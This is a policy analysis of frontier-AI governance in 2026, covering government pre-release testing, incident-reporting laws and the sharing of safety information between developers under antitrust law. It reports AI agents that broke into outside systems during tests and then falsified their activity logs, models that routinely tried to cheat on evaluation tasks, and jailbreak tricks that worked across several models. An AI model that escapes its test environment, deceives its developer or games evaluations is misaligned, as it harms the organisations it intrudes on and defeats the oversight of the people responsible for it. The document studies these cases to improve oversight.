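On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry that would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse resembles the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it handles only software flaws, so a report that a model can help with biological weapons would have to go somewhere else.

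The order also created a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" get it next.

The access lasts "up to 30 days" before the other partners receive the model, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. An earlier draft had 90 days, as Just Security explains, and the later version added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May some officials favoured a system in which the government saw new models first but could not block them. The order's text roughly adopts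 that system.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not easily comply otherwise, and that the dispute involved a possible jailbreak. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". The administration agreed to a broad launch in July.

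By then the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use the models in the United States and abroad. The White House reviewed the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it.

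What outsiders know about the framework comes mostly from people who described it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- it covers only closed models, meaning those whose weights the public cannot download;
- it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk;
- during the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access, with detailed logs of who used the model;
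- officials from several agencies would take part in the review;
- officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

Testing near-final versions is better for predicting what users will get and would avoid the kind of confusion that arose over different versions of Mythos Preview, but it leaves less time to change anything. Testers need an early version to warn the developer in time and a late one to check the final safeguards, so it would be better to ask for both. Leaving out open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model after it discovers a problem, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an early test would be more useful for an open model.

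The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The public did not know which models it covers or who may read it, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy, was to deliver its own report within 120 days. That would be about the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement on 4 October.

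### The request to let American testers go first

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests unreleased models by voluntary arrangement. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before releasing that model on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

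A likely reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

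The official argued that the United States should secure its own systems before sharing such models with partners. This argument has some merit. Every extra copy of an unreleased model gives thieves another chance to steal it, and a government that has just learned of a new way to attack its computers will want to fix them first. A short American head start would also do Britain little harm if the developer then waited for the British tests before releasing the model.

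Nothing guarantees that the company will wait for British testers before releasing the model. If American testers take 30 days and the company releases the model on day 31, British testers get it on the same day as everyone else, including attackers. Any earlier warning would have to come from American officials. They could share their findings, but because the benchmark is classified, they would have to decide what Britain may see. British officials would then be relying on a summary of American tests, though their institute exists to run its own.

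The arrangement also puts the better-funded institute second. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Two teams with different methods are more likely to notice a problem than one, and UK AISI's results help American officials as well. Other governments and the public can also use the findings UK AISI has published, such as its results on Mythos Preview's simulated network attacks. They will learn less if UK AISI loses access and CAISI publishes nothing.

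The request created a conflict for a developer between two governments whose goodwill it needs. The EU's AI Office is in a different position because signatories of the Code of Practice must give it a Model Report when they put a model on the EU market, though this duty presumably would not apply to a model that only American organisations can use.

In October, the White House reversed its decision to block British testing, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. That removed the immediate problem, but a policy that changed twice in about six weeks is a weak basis for planning. Two days after that report, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents sharing with foreign governments.

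### Objections to voluntary access

Either side can end a voluntary arrangement. The American agreements have no legal basis, as The Next Web points out, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI lacks permanent legal standing. Britain's experience shows that a third party can also interrupt access, even when the tester and the developer both want to continue. The main American developers have kept taking part so far, perhaps partly because they want government contracts or fear stricter rules, but those reasons could disappear.

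Other critics say the American scheme isn't really voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies saw what happened to Anthropic and concluded that they had to take part. FAI's *What Should Be Done* reached much the same view in June 2026. In response, the White House told CNBC that it does not "provide approvals for AI releases", but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays CNBC's report that the companies' lists of early partners would now need explicit government approval.

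The critics' argument is the stronger one for the summer of 2026. OpenAI changed its launch plan because the government asked, and waited for permission to go further. It is less certain that OpenAI acted out of fear, since it had been discussing the release with officials before the action against Anthropic. The difference in how the two companies were treated was also hard to explain. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber while Mythos 5 was under restriction, although GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. One benchmark doesn't prove that two models are equally dangerous, and the alleged jailbreak may explain the difference in treatment. Without published criteria, a developer cannot tell which finding will lead to a restriction, and may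 decide that it is safest to tell the government as little as possible.

Some information should stay secret, such as the questions in a hacking benchmark, which developers could train on and attackers could learn from. That does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the procedure for reviewing one. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The American center has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The center could publish the name and version of each model it tested, the number of days it had, whether the safeguards were off and a one-paragraph conclusion, at little risk to security. If even the model's existence is secret, the notice could wait until release.

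Testers also depend on the goodwill of the developer, which decides which version to send, how early to send it, and how much help its engineers give. De Zoete attributes his institute's access to "trusted relationships", and a tester that relies on them has a reason to soften a harsh finding about a company whose next model it wants to see. This is hard to detect, because a softened report looks like one that found only minor problems. An agreement made before the results are known can reduce the pressure by guaranteeing a minimum testing time and the right to publish. The agency can also record every request that the developer refuses.

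The last worry is that governments will use their access for purposes other than testing. The NSA defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds vulnerabilities is useful for both. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the testing programme. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a directive of 5 June that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. None of this shows that officials have used a test copy to attack anyone. But the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, so a developer has reason to ask what else officials might do with a model without safeguards.

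Order 14409 calls for limits on use and disclosure, and for protections for intellectual property and against insiders, but outsiders cannot check whether the secret framework contains adequate safeguards. A developer should therefore put its own terms in writing before it hands over a model: testers may use the copy only for evaluation, and the agency will log every session and delete the copy on a fixed date. The developer could also keep the weights on its own servers and let officials connect to them, which makes misuse easier to detect. But the developer could then see the testers' questions, so this would not work for the weapons scientist whose questions are classified.

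## Reporting incidents

Early access helps officials find problems before a model is released. If something still goes wrong, or goes wrong inside the company before any official has seen the model, officials depend on the developer to tell them. The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 already set deadlines for such reports, and New York's RAISE Act will add its own on 1 January 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that Illinois defines a reportable incident in the same way as California and New York.

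### Noticing the event

The deadlines start only when the developer learns of the event, so slow detection can delay a report more than slow paperwork. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this sometime in August, 44 to 74 days later, and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The victim of an incident may notice it before the developer does. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A developer should therefore have a contact point that other companies' security staff can reach at any hour. It should also search its own logs whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

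Under the European Commission's Code, signatories look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and downstream developers how to report problems, either to the company or directly to the authorities. According to a recital in the Code, relevant information is often scattered and may be overwritten before the company learns of an incident. The company therefore has to set up its record-keeping in advance, and it has to keep incident records for at least five years. For an agent, useful records include the model version, who started the run, which safeguards were on and which outside systems the agent contacted.

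Someone also has to be responsible for filing reports. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. These would help it contain an incident but do not establish who would notify an authority. The Chinese developer Z.ai was more specific, saying it had a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and contacts at the relevant government agencies, and had run a full emergency drill within the past year. The institute relied on the companies' own descriptions, and the other developers may since have written procedures.

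### Deciding whether it qualifies

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

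The first three definitions require actual harm. A developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with them. If a model escapes and runs on someone else's servers for a month without injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the model's deception meets the fourth definition.

The second definition depends on both the damage and what the model did. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that costs $2 billion, the developer has a good argument that it has nothing to report, because a person was overseeing the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions and adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

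The EU Code's triggers are much wider. They include serious harm to one person's physical or mental health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They also include serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is hurt. The model's involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion of it is enough to trigger reporting.

In the invented example from the first section, a criminal used a known trick to get past a model's refusals and then broke into a water company. California would not require a report, because the criminal was in control and the harm fell far below the threshold. The EU Code would require one if the breach was serious, but it does not define "serious" for cybersecurity breaches.

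The developer must also work out whether the law covers it. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under SB 53 in late January 2026. Other companies may have trained models above the computing threshold without publishing the figures, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company that reported nothing had a duty to report. California encourages but does not require reports about smaller models.

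### How the rules applied to the 2026 cases

The dates below for the attack on Hugging Face and its discovery come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

| | Medicare files | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
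| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Event | 18 June | 11–13 July | From April |
| Developer learned of it | August | 20 July | By 30 July |
| Notice and publication | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | Anthropic published on 30 July |
| California | No qualifying harm; deception would have to meet the fourth definition | Below the threshold, according to a state official | Not covered, according to press reports |
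| EU Code | Five-day limit arguable | Five-day limit probably applied | Five-day limit probably applied if the breaches were serious |

New York's law was not yet in force for any of these cases. Ordinary data-protection or cybersecurity laws may also have required notices, and the duties in New York's law apply in addition to any others.

The Hugging Face breach is the best test case for SB 53, because officials and lawyers have discussed it in detail. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Only the law's fourth definition of an incident could have applied, since nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena found in July that the breach arguably met one part of that definition, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure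 hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure that it met the part about deception, because no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

In late August, after Snow spoke, outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI. The remaining question is whether the breach showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest requirement to meet, because the breach did little financial damage and was far from causing mass casualties. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. A cautious company could have filed a report on that basis, and California should at least have reconsidered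 its answer in September.

For the Hugging Face breach, the requirement for harm was a bigger obstacle than the fact that one of the models was unreleased, which people sometimes blame for the gap. SB 53's incident duty also covers unreleased models, and its report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A model may fall outside the law early in training, before it passes the computing threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training.

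The EU Code fits the breach better. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due within five days, by 25 July. It could argue that the Code did not apply to the unreleased model, but the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in limited release. In the Medicare case, even if OpenAI learned of the event on 31 August, the deadline would have been 5 September. OpenAI could reply that the Code is meant to prevent harm in the EU and this harm occurred in Australia.

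That argument would be harder to make about an incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the incident, which had not previously been disclosed. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the lack of a public notice does not prove that OpenAI failed to report it.

A developer can be sued over an incident even when it isn't reportable. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state sued under a general law against unfair business practices, alleging that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and had misled the public. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling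 the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the state was singling it out over something every major lab had found.

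### Sending the first report

In the EU, the deadline for reporting a qualifying event depends on the type of harm, while in the two states it depends on the urgency. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives the New York deadlines.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
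| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

The EU deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it first hears of the event. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't gain time under New York's rule by delaying its determination.

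The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police. A developer should still send the state office its normal report, because the office may not hear from the police. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The required contents also differ:

| Information | EU Code | California and New York |
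|---|---|---|
| Date | Start and end | Yes |
| Why the event qualifies | Not listed | Yes |
| What happened | The chain of events, the harm and who suffered it | A short, plain statement |
| The model | Which one, and the evidence of its involvement | Only whether the incident involved internal use |
| Response | What the developer has done or plans to do | Not listed |
| Advice | What the authorities should do, if anything | Not listed |

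A developer could meet either state's reporting requirements without naming the model. Using the EU list everywhere would be better, because an official who receives only a date and a short statement will have to call the company to learn anything useful.

Suppose the police contact the developer about the water company on 9 March. If the breach is serious, the first report to the AI Office is due by 14 March, and might read:

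> Police told us on 9 March that someone had used our model to break into a water company. Our logs show that one account did this on 3 and 4 March, using the version we released in January. The attacker copied customer records. The company says the water supply was not affected. The attacker got past the model's refusals with a method that we found in February and had not finished blocking. We have closed the account and preserved its logs. We do not yet know whether other accounts used the method. We suggest that the national cybersecurity agency warn other water companies.

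The report leaves one important question open, which the Code allows as long as the developer records what it doesn't yet know. A lawyer would most want to remove the sentence about the unfinished repair. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this might not stop someone from using the same facts in a lawsuit elsewhere. The sentence should still stay in, because it lets officials see that the weakness may not be fixed yet.

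### Updating the report and finding the cause

An EU signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. In the example, the first would be due by 11 April. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm where possible and taken measures to assess and reduce the related risks. If that happens on 20 April, the final report is due 60 days later, on 19 June. The developer largely decides when it has done enough, so an official who sees a long series of updates with little information in them should ask what is delaying the repair.

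California and New York let developers amend their incident reports but don't require them to, and neither state requires a final report. Under these laws alone, an authority might never learn why an incident happened.

The EU's final report includes a root-cause analysis. It describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around. It also covers related patterns, such as data on near misses. Arnold and Llerena collected questions that the first public accounts of the Hugging Face breach left open, and most of them would suit any incident involving an agent:

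- How hard was it for the model to get out of the test environment?
- Did the instructions or incentives encourage the behaviour?
- Which safeguards were missing compared with the public version?
- How did the developer notice, and how long did it take to respond?
- Had it seen similar behaviour before?
- When did it tell the people affected?
- Is any of the harm continuing?
- What will it change before it uses the model again?

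The question about similar behaviour is especially important in the OpenAI case because, according to Mission Local, the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An analysis that ends with "the model behaved unexpectedly" would not explain why earlier warnings did not lead the company to stop or change its tests. In the water company case, the equivalent question is why the developer took more than a month to fix a weakness it had already found.

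A company may prefer not to investigate itself thoroughly. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers because authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

### Telling the people affected

Under the incident-reporting rules in the EU Code, California and New York, developers report to authorities but are not required to tell the victim, who may need the information most urgently. Until Australia heard from OpenAI, for example, it could not use the company's information to check which files the agent had opened, whether the agent had changed anything, or whether the weakness was still there.

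A developer should contact the victim as soon as it has identified them, even if it can't yet explain the cause. The first message can be short, but it should state when the model had access, what the model appears to have opened or changed, whether the access has ended and whom to call. It should also give technical details that help the victim search their own logs. If the police ask for a delay, the developer can record the request and its date.

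Victims can report a critical safety incident without waiting for the developer, because California and New York must both give the public a way to do so, although the agencies may choose not to review those reports. The harm threshold is also a problem here, because a company that suffered a break-in without injuries would have to argue that the incident qualified.

### Near misses and reports that come too early

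The EU Code defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents to include both near misses and events that caused harm. It noted that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies would interpret a vague definition of an incident differently. It is also concerned about receiving too many minor reports, which has some basis. METR found that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and if every attempt were reportable, a single round of testing could produce hundreds of reports. But the 80 incidents that Bonta counted at OpenAI would not overwhelm an agency, since even if they all happened in one year, there would be fewer than two a week. The Forum says aviation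 and nuclear energy offer useful lessons, but gives no figures from either industry on how many reports are too many.

Voluntary disclosure, which the Forum prefers for near misses, had a mixed record in 2026. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach without a legal order and within a day of discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, which may have prompted them to search their own logs. Journalists made the German case public about four months after it happened.

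Authorities could avoid most of the excess reports by requiring prompt notice only when a model enters, or tries to enter, an outside system without permission, whether or not it causes harm. Developers could report other near misses as totals, with a few examples, in their quarterly internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the law can cover more events if each report takes little work, and suggest letting companies anonymize and combine some reports.

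The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that the developer has already found the root cause. The EU Code mostly avoids this by leaving the root cause out of the first report. New York asks for less information, but the developer must explain why the event qualifies, which could be difficult within 72 hours. To report deception, a developer has to conclude that the model's behaviour demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe, and that may take weeks of investigation. A simple notice that something serious may have happened would be easier to write and more useful. Officials should treat the notice as provisional, and the developer should correct it as it learns more.

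California may widen its definition. On 18 September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A wider definition would cover more of the 2026 cases, but companies could still dispute whether they had lost control.

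OpenAI's proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, is more concrete. It asks that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This covers the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, but it would miss an agent that damaged a website without exposing anything confidential, or one that sabotaged its own developer's systems. Lawmakers would also need to add a duty to report the findings, because the proposal asks only for monitoring.

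From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the state keeps to the interpretation Snow gave in August, the first summary could leave out the Hugging Face breach.

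## Sharing safety information with competing developers

Incident reports go to authorities, but the people who could use the information soonest often work for a rival developer. If one company's agents can break out of a test environment, another company's may be able to as well. The second company's engineers can check within days if someone tells them what to look for.

### Why a rival's finding is useful

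The same trick often works on models from different companies. OpenAI (2025) describes a test in which its own models and Anthropic's had to act as maths tutors, giving hints but never the answer. Testers then tried to talk the models into breaking this rule. Several prompts each succeeded against at least five of the seven models. In the most effective prompt, which worked on six of the seven, the tester calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching.

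OpenAI saw a similar pattern with harmful requests. The attack that worked best on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was rewording a request as a question about how people did something in the past. It worked much more consistently on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted it. Finding a flaw in one model is therefore a good reason to test another, but doesn't prove that the other has the same flaw.

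Checking for a known trick is much easier than discovering it. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, similarly note that when testing agents for bad behaviour, there are too many possible scenarios for any single team to explore. Attackers also switch developers. A criminal whose account OpenAI closes can open one with Google the same day, and Google would have no record of the earlier attempts.

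### Why developers hold back

A company can benefit from other companies' findings without contributing any of its own. Suppose six developers each find one flaw a month. Writing up a flaw for the others takes 20 hours, and each recipient saves 30 hours of searching. If all six share, each spends 20 hours and saves 150. A company that keeps its own finding secret still saves 150 hours and avoids the 20 hours of writing. If every company keeps its findings secret for this reason, none of them saves any time. Kolt and colleagues would limit the information to companies that contribute, though a company could satisfy that rule with trivial findings.

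Warning competitors about a danger can also reveal how far a developer's research has got, for example if it tells them that its unreleased model can break into hospital software. Safety is also a selling point, so a company that spent a year building a good filter may not want its competitors to have an equally good one a month later.

Lawyers also worry that someone suing a company could use a shared memo to show that the company knew about a flaw, and that the memo might trigger a legal duty to report. US export rules can restrict giving technical information to foreign nationals, even inside the United States, and AI companies employ many of them. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, asked Congress on 4 June 2026 for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The concern about export controls was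 reasonable, because eight days later the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before they signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, the Forum spent a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It also tried some small briefings. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum alerted researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports.

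The agreement covers three categories of information. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Ways to defeat a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data | A phrasing that gets past a biology filter |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, including who is doing it and how | Internet addresses used by a group trying to steal model weights |
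| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously | An agent that copies itself to outside servers |

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. A recipient may use the information to:

- detect threats and profile attackers;
- develop models more safely, for example by generating training data that closes a known gap;
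- prepare plans for responding to incidents;
- design safety and security evaluations;
- strengthen safeguards against known attacks;
- do safety research;
- write internal safety policies and compliance procedures;
- monitor for misuse and unauthorized access;
- find and repair vulnerabilities in its own systems.

These limits would be hard to enforce. A researcher who learns that a rival's model has a new ability can't forget it when she plans her own work, and nobody could easily prove that she used it. This matters little for jailbreaks, since knowing about one is almost no help in building a better product, but it gives companies a strong reason to share less about capabilities.

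The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In its public accounts, the Forum does not explain whether a recipient may pass a warning to its customers or to a government, or what happens if a member leaks one.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

In its first-year report, from February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for *dual-use prompts*, requests in biology or cybersecurity whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. The May brief says the sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

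Outsiders can't check this because the Forum publishes no counts or cases. They don't know how many warnings members exchanged, whether all six contributed, how long warnings took to arrive, or what any company changed after reading one. The claim about improvements may well be true, but it would be true even if members had made only a few small fixes.

Such a channel should help with problems like the incidents of summer 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Anthropic's models had been breaking into other organisations during tests since April. A warning in May could have led every member to check its test environments. If members did exchange private warnings, these did not prevent the July attack on Hugging Face.

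The Forum could publish a few annual figures without revealing anything sensitive: how many items were in each category, how many members contributed, the median delay between discovery and sharing, and how many repairs recipients confirmed. It could also describe one old flaw that everyone has since fixed.

### What competition law allows

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may exchange information, but they risk breaking the law if the exchange helps them coordinate prices, output or product launches. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts pointed to a past statement by US antitrust authorities allowing companies to share cybersecurity information. In that 2014 statement, the authorities reasoned that technical details of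 threats are very different from prices and business plans.

The table applies this reasoning to AI. It is a rough guide, and a developer should ask a lawyer about any real exchange.

| What rivals exchange or agree | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How a jailbreak works and how to test for it | Low | It is a technical fact, and each company decides alone how to respond |
| Test methods and datasets | Low | Each company can use them to improve its own model |
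| A dangerous ability of an unreleased model | Medium | It can reveal progress and product plans |
| Release dates, prices or customers | High | Companies could use them to stop competing |
| A promise to delay releases | High | It reduces output |
| A promise not to do more for safety than the law requires | High | It ends competition to make safer products |

Companies should keep a record of what they discuss at technical meetings, because useful cooperation can turn into an illegal agreement. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, from the French technology site Clubic, recalls that carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to reduce them further than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

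In the invented biology case, the developer could safely explain its filter's weakness to rivals on a call. If someone then suggested that they all postpone their launches until everyone had a fix, the companies would be negotiating over output, even if their motives were good. Each company should decide by itself, after the call, whether to postpone.

Antitrust specialists disagree about how far a safety motive protects such an agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote on LinkedIn that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks competition economists will look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He suggests the companies should have emphasized joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.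 Bergmayer's advice is safer for a developer because it doesn't depend on persuading a court that a catastrophe was likely.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei asked for.

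OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the companies did not need an antitrust waiver to talk about safety. That seems right for sharing information about jailbreaks and test methods. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Agreeing to slow development is legally much riskier. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a coordinated slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, cover it only in part. That law limits the damages for joint research ventures that notify the authorities but does not make every agreement between their members legal.

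Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) covers an antitrust case against the four companies (SpaceXAI was previously called xAI). The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* adds that the plaintiffs filed in federal court in Northern California and say a slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions. They cite the company leaders' public support for Amodei's essay and a July statement in which senior staff acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Although the suit is about slowing development rather than exchanging safety findings, it may still make companies' lawyers nervous about what their engineers write to each other.

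Cybersecurity law offers firmer protection for some exchanges. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange *cyber threat indicators* or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. An indicator is technical information that identifies an attack or a weakness in a computer system. This definition fits the network addresses of people trying to steal model weights. It fits a jailbreak for pathogen advice poorly, because the attacker leaves the computer system and its data intact, and it hardly fits a report that a model has become better at biology.

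The act is also unreliable for long-term planning. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and in November Congress revived it only until 30 January 2026. Protection after that date depends on further extensions, so a developer should confirm that the act is in force before relying on it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

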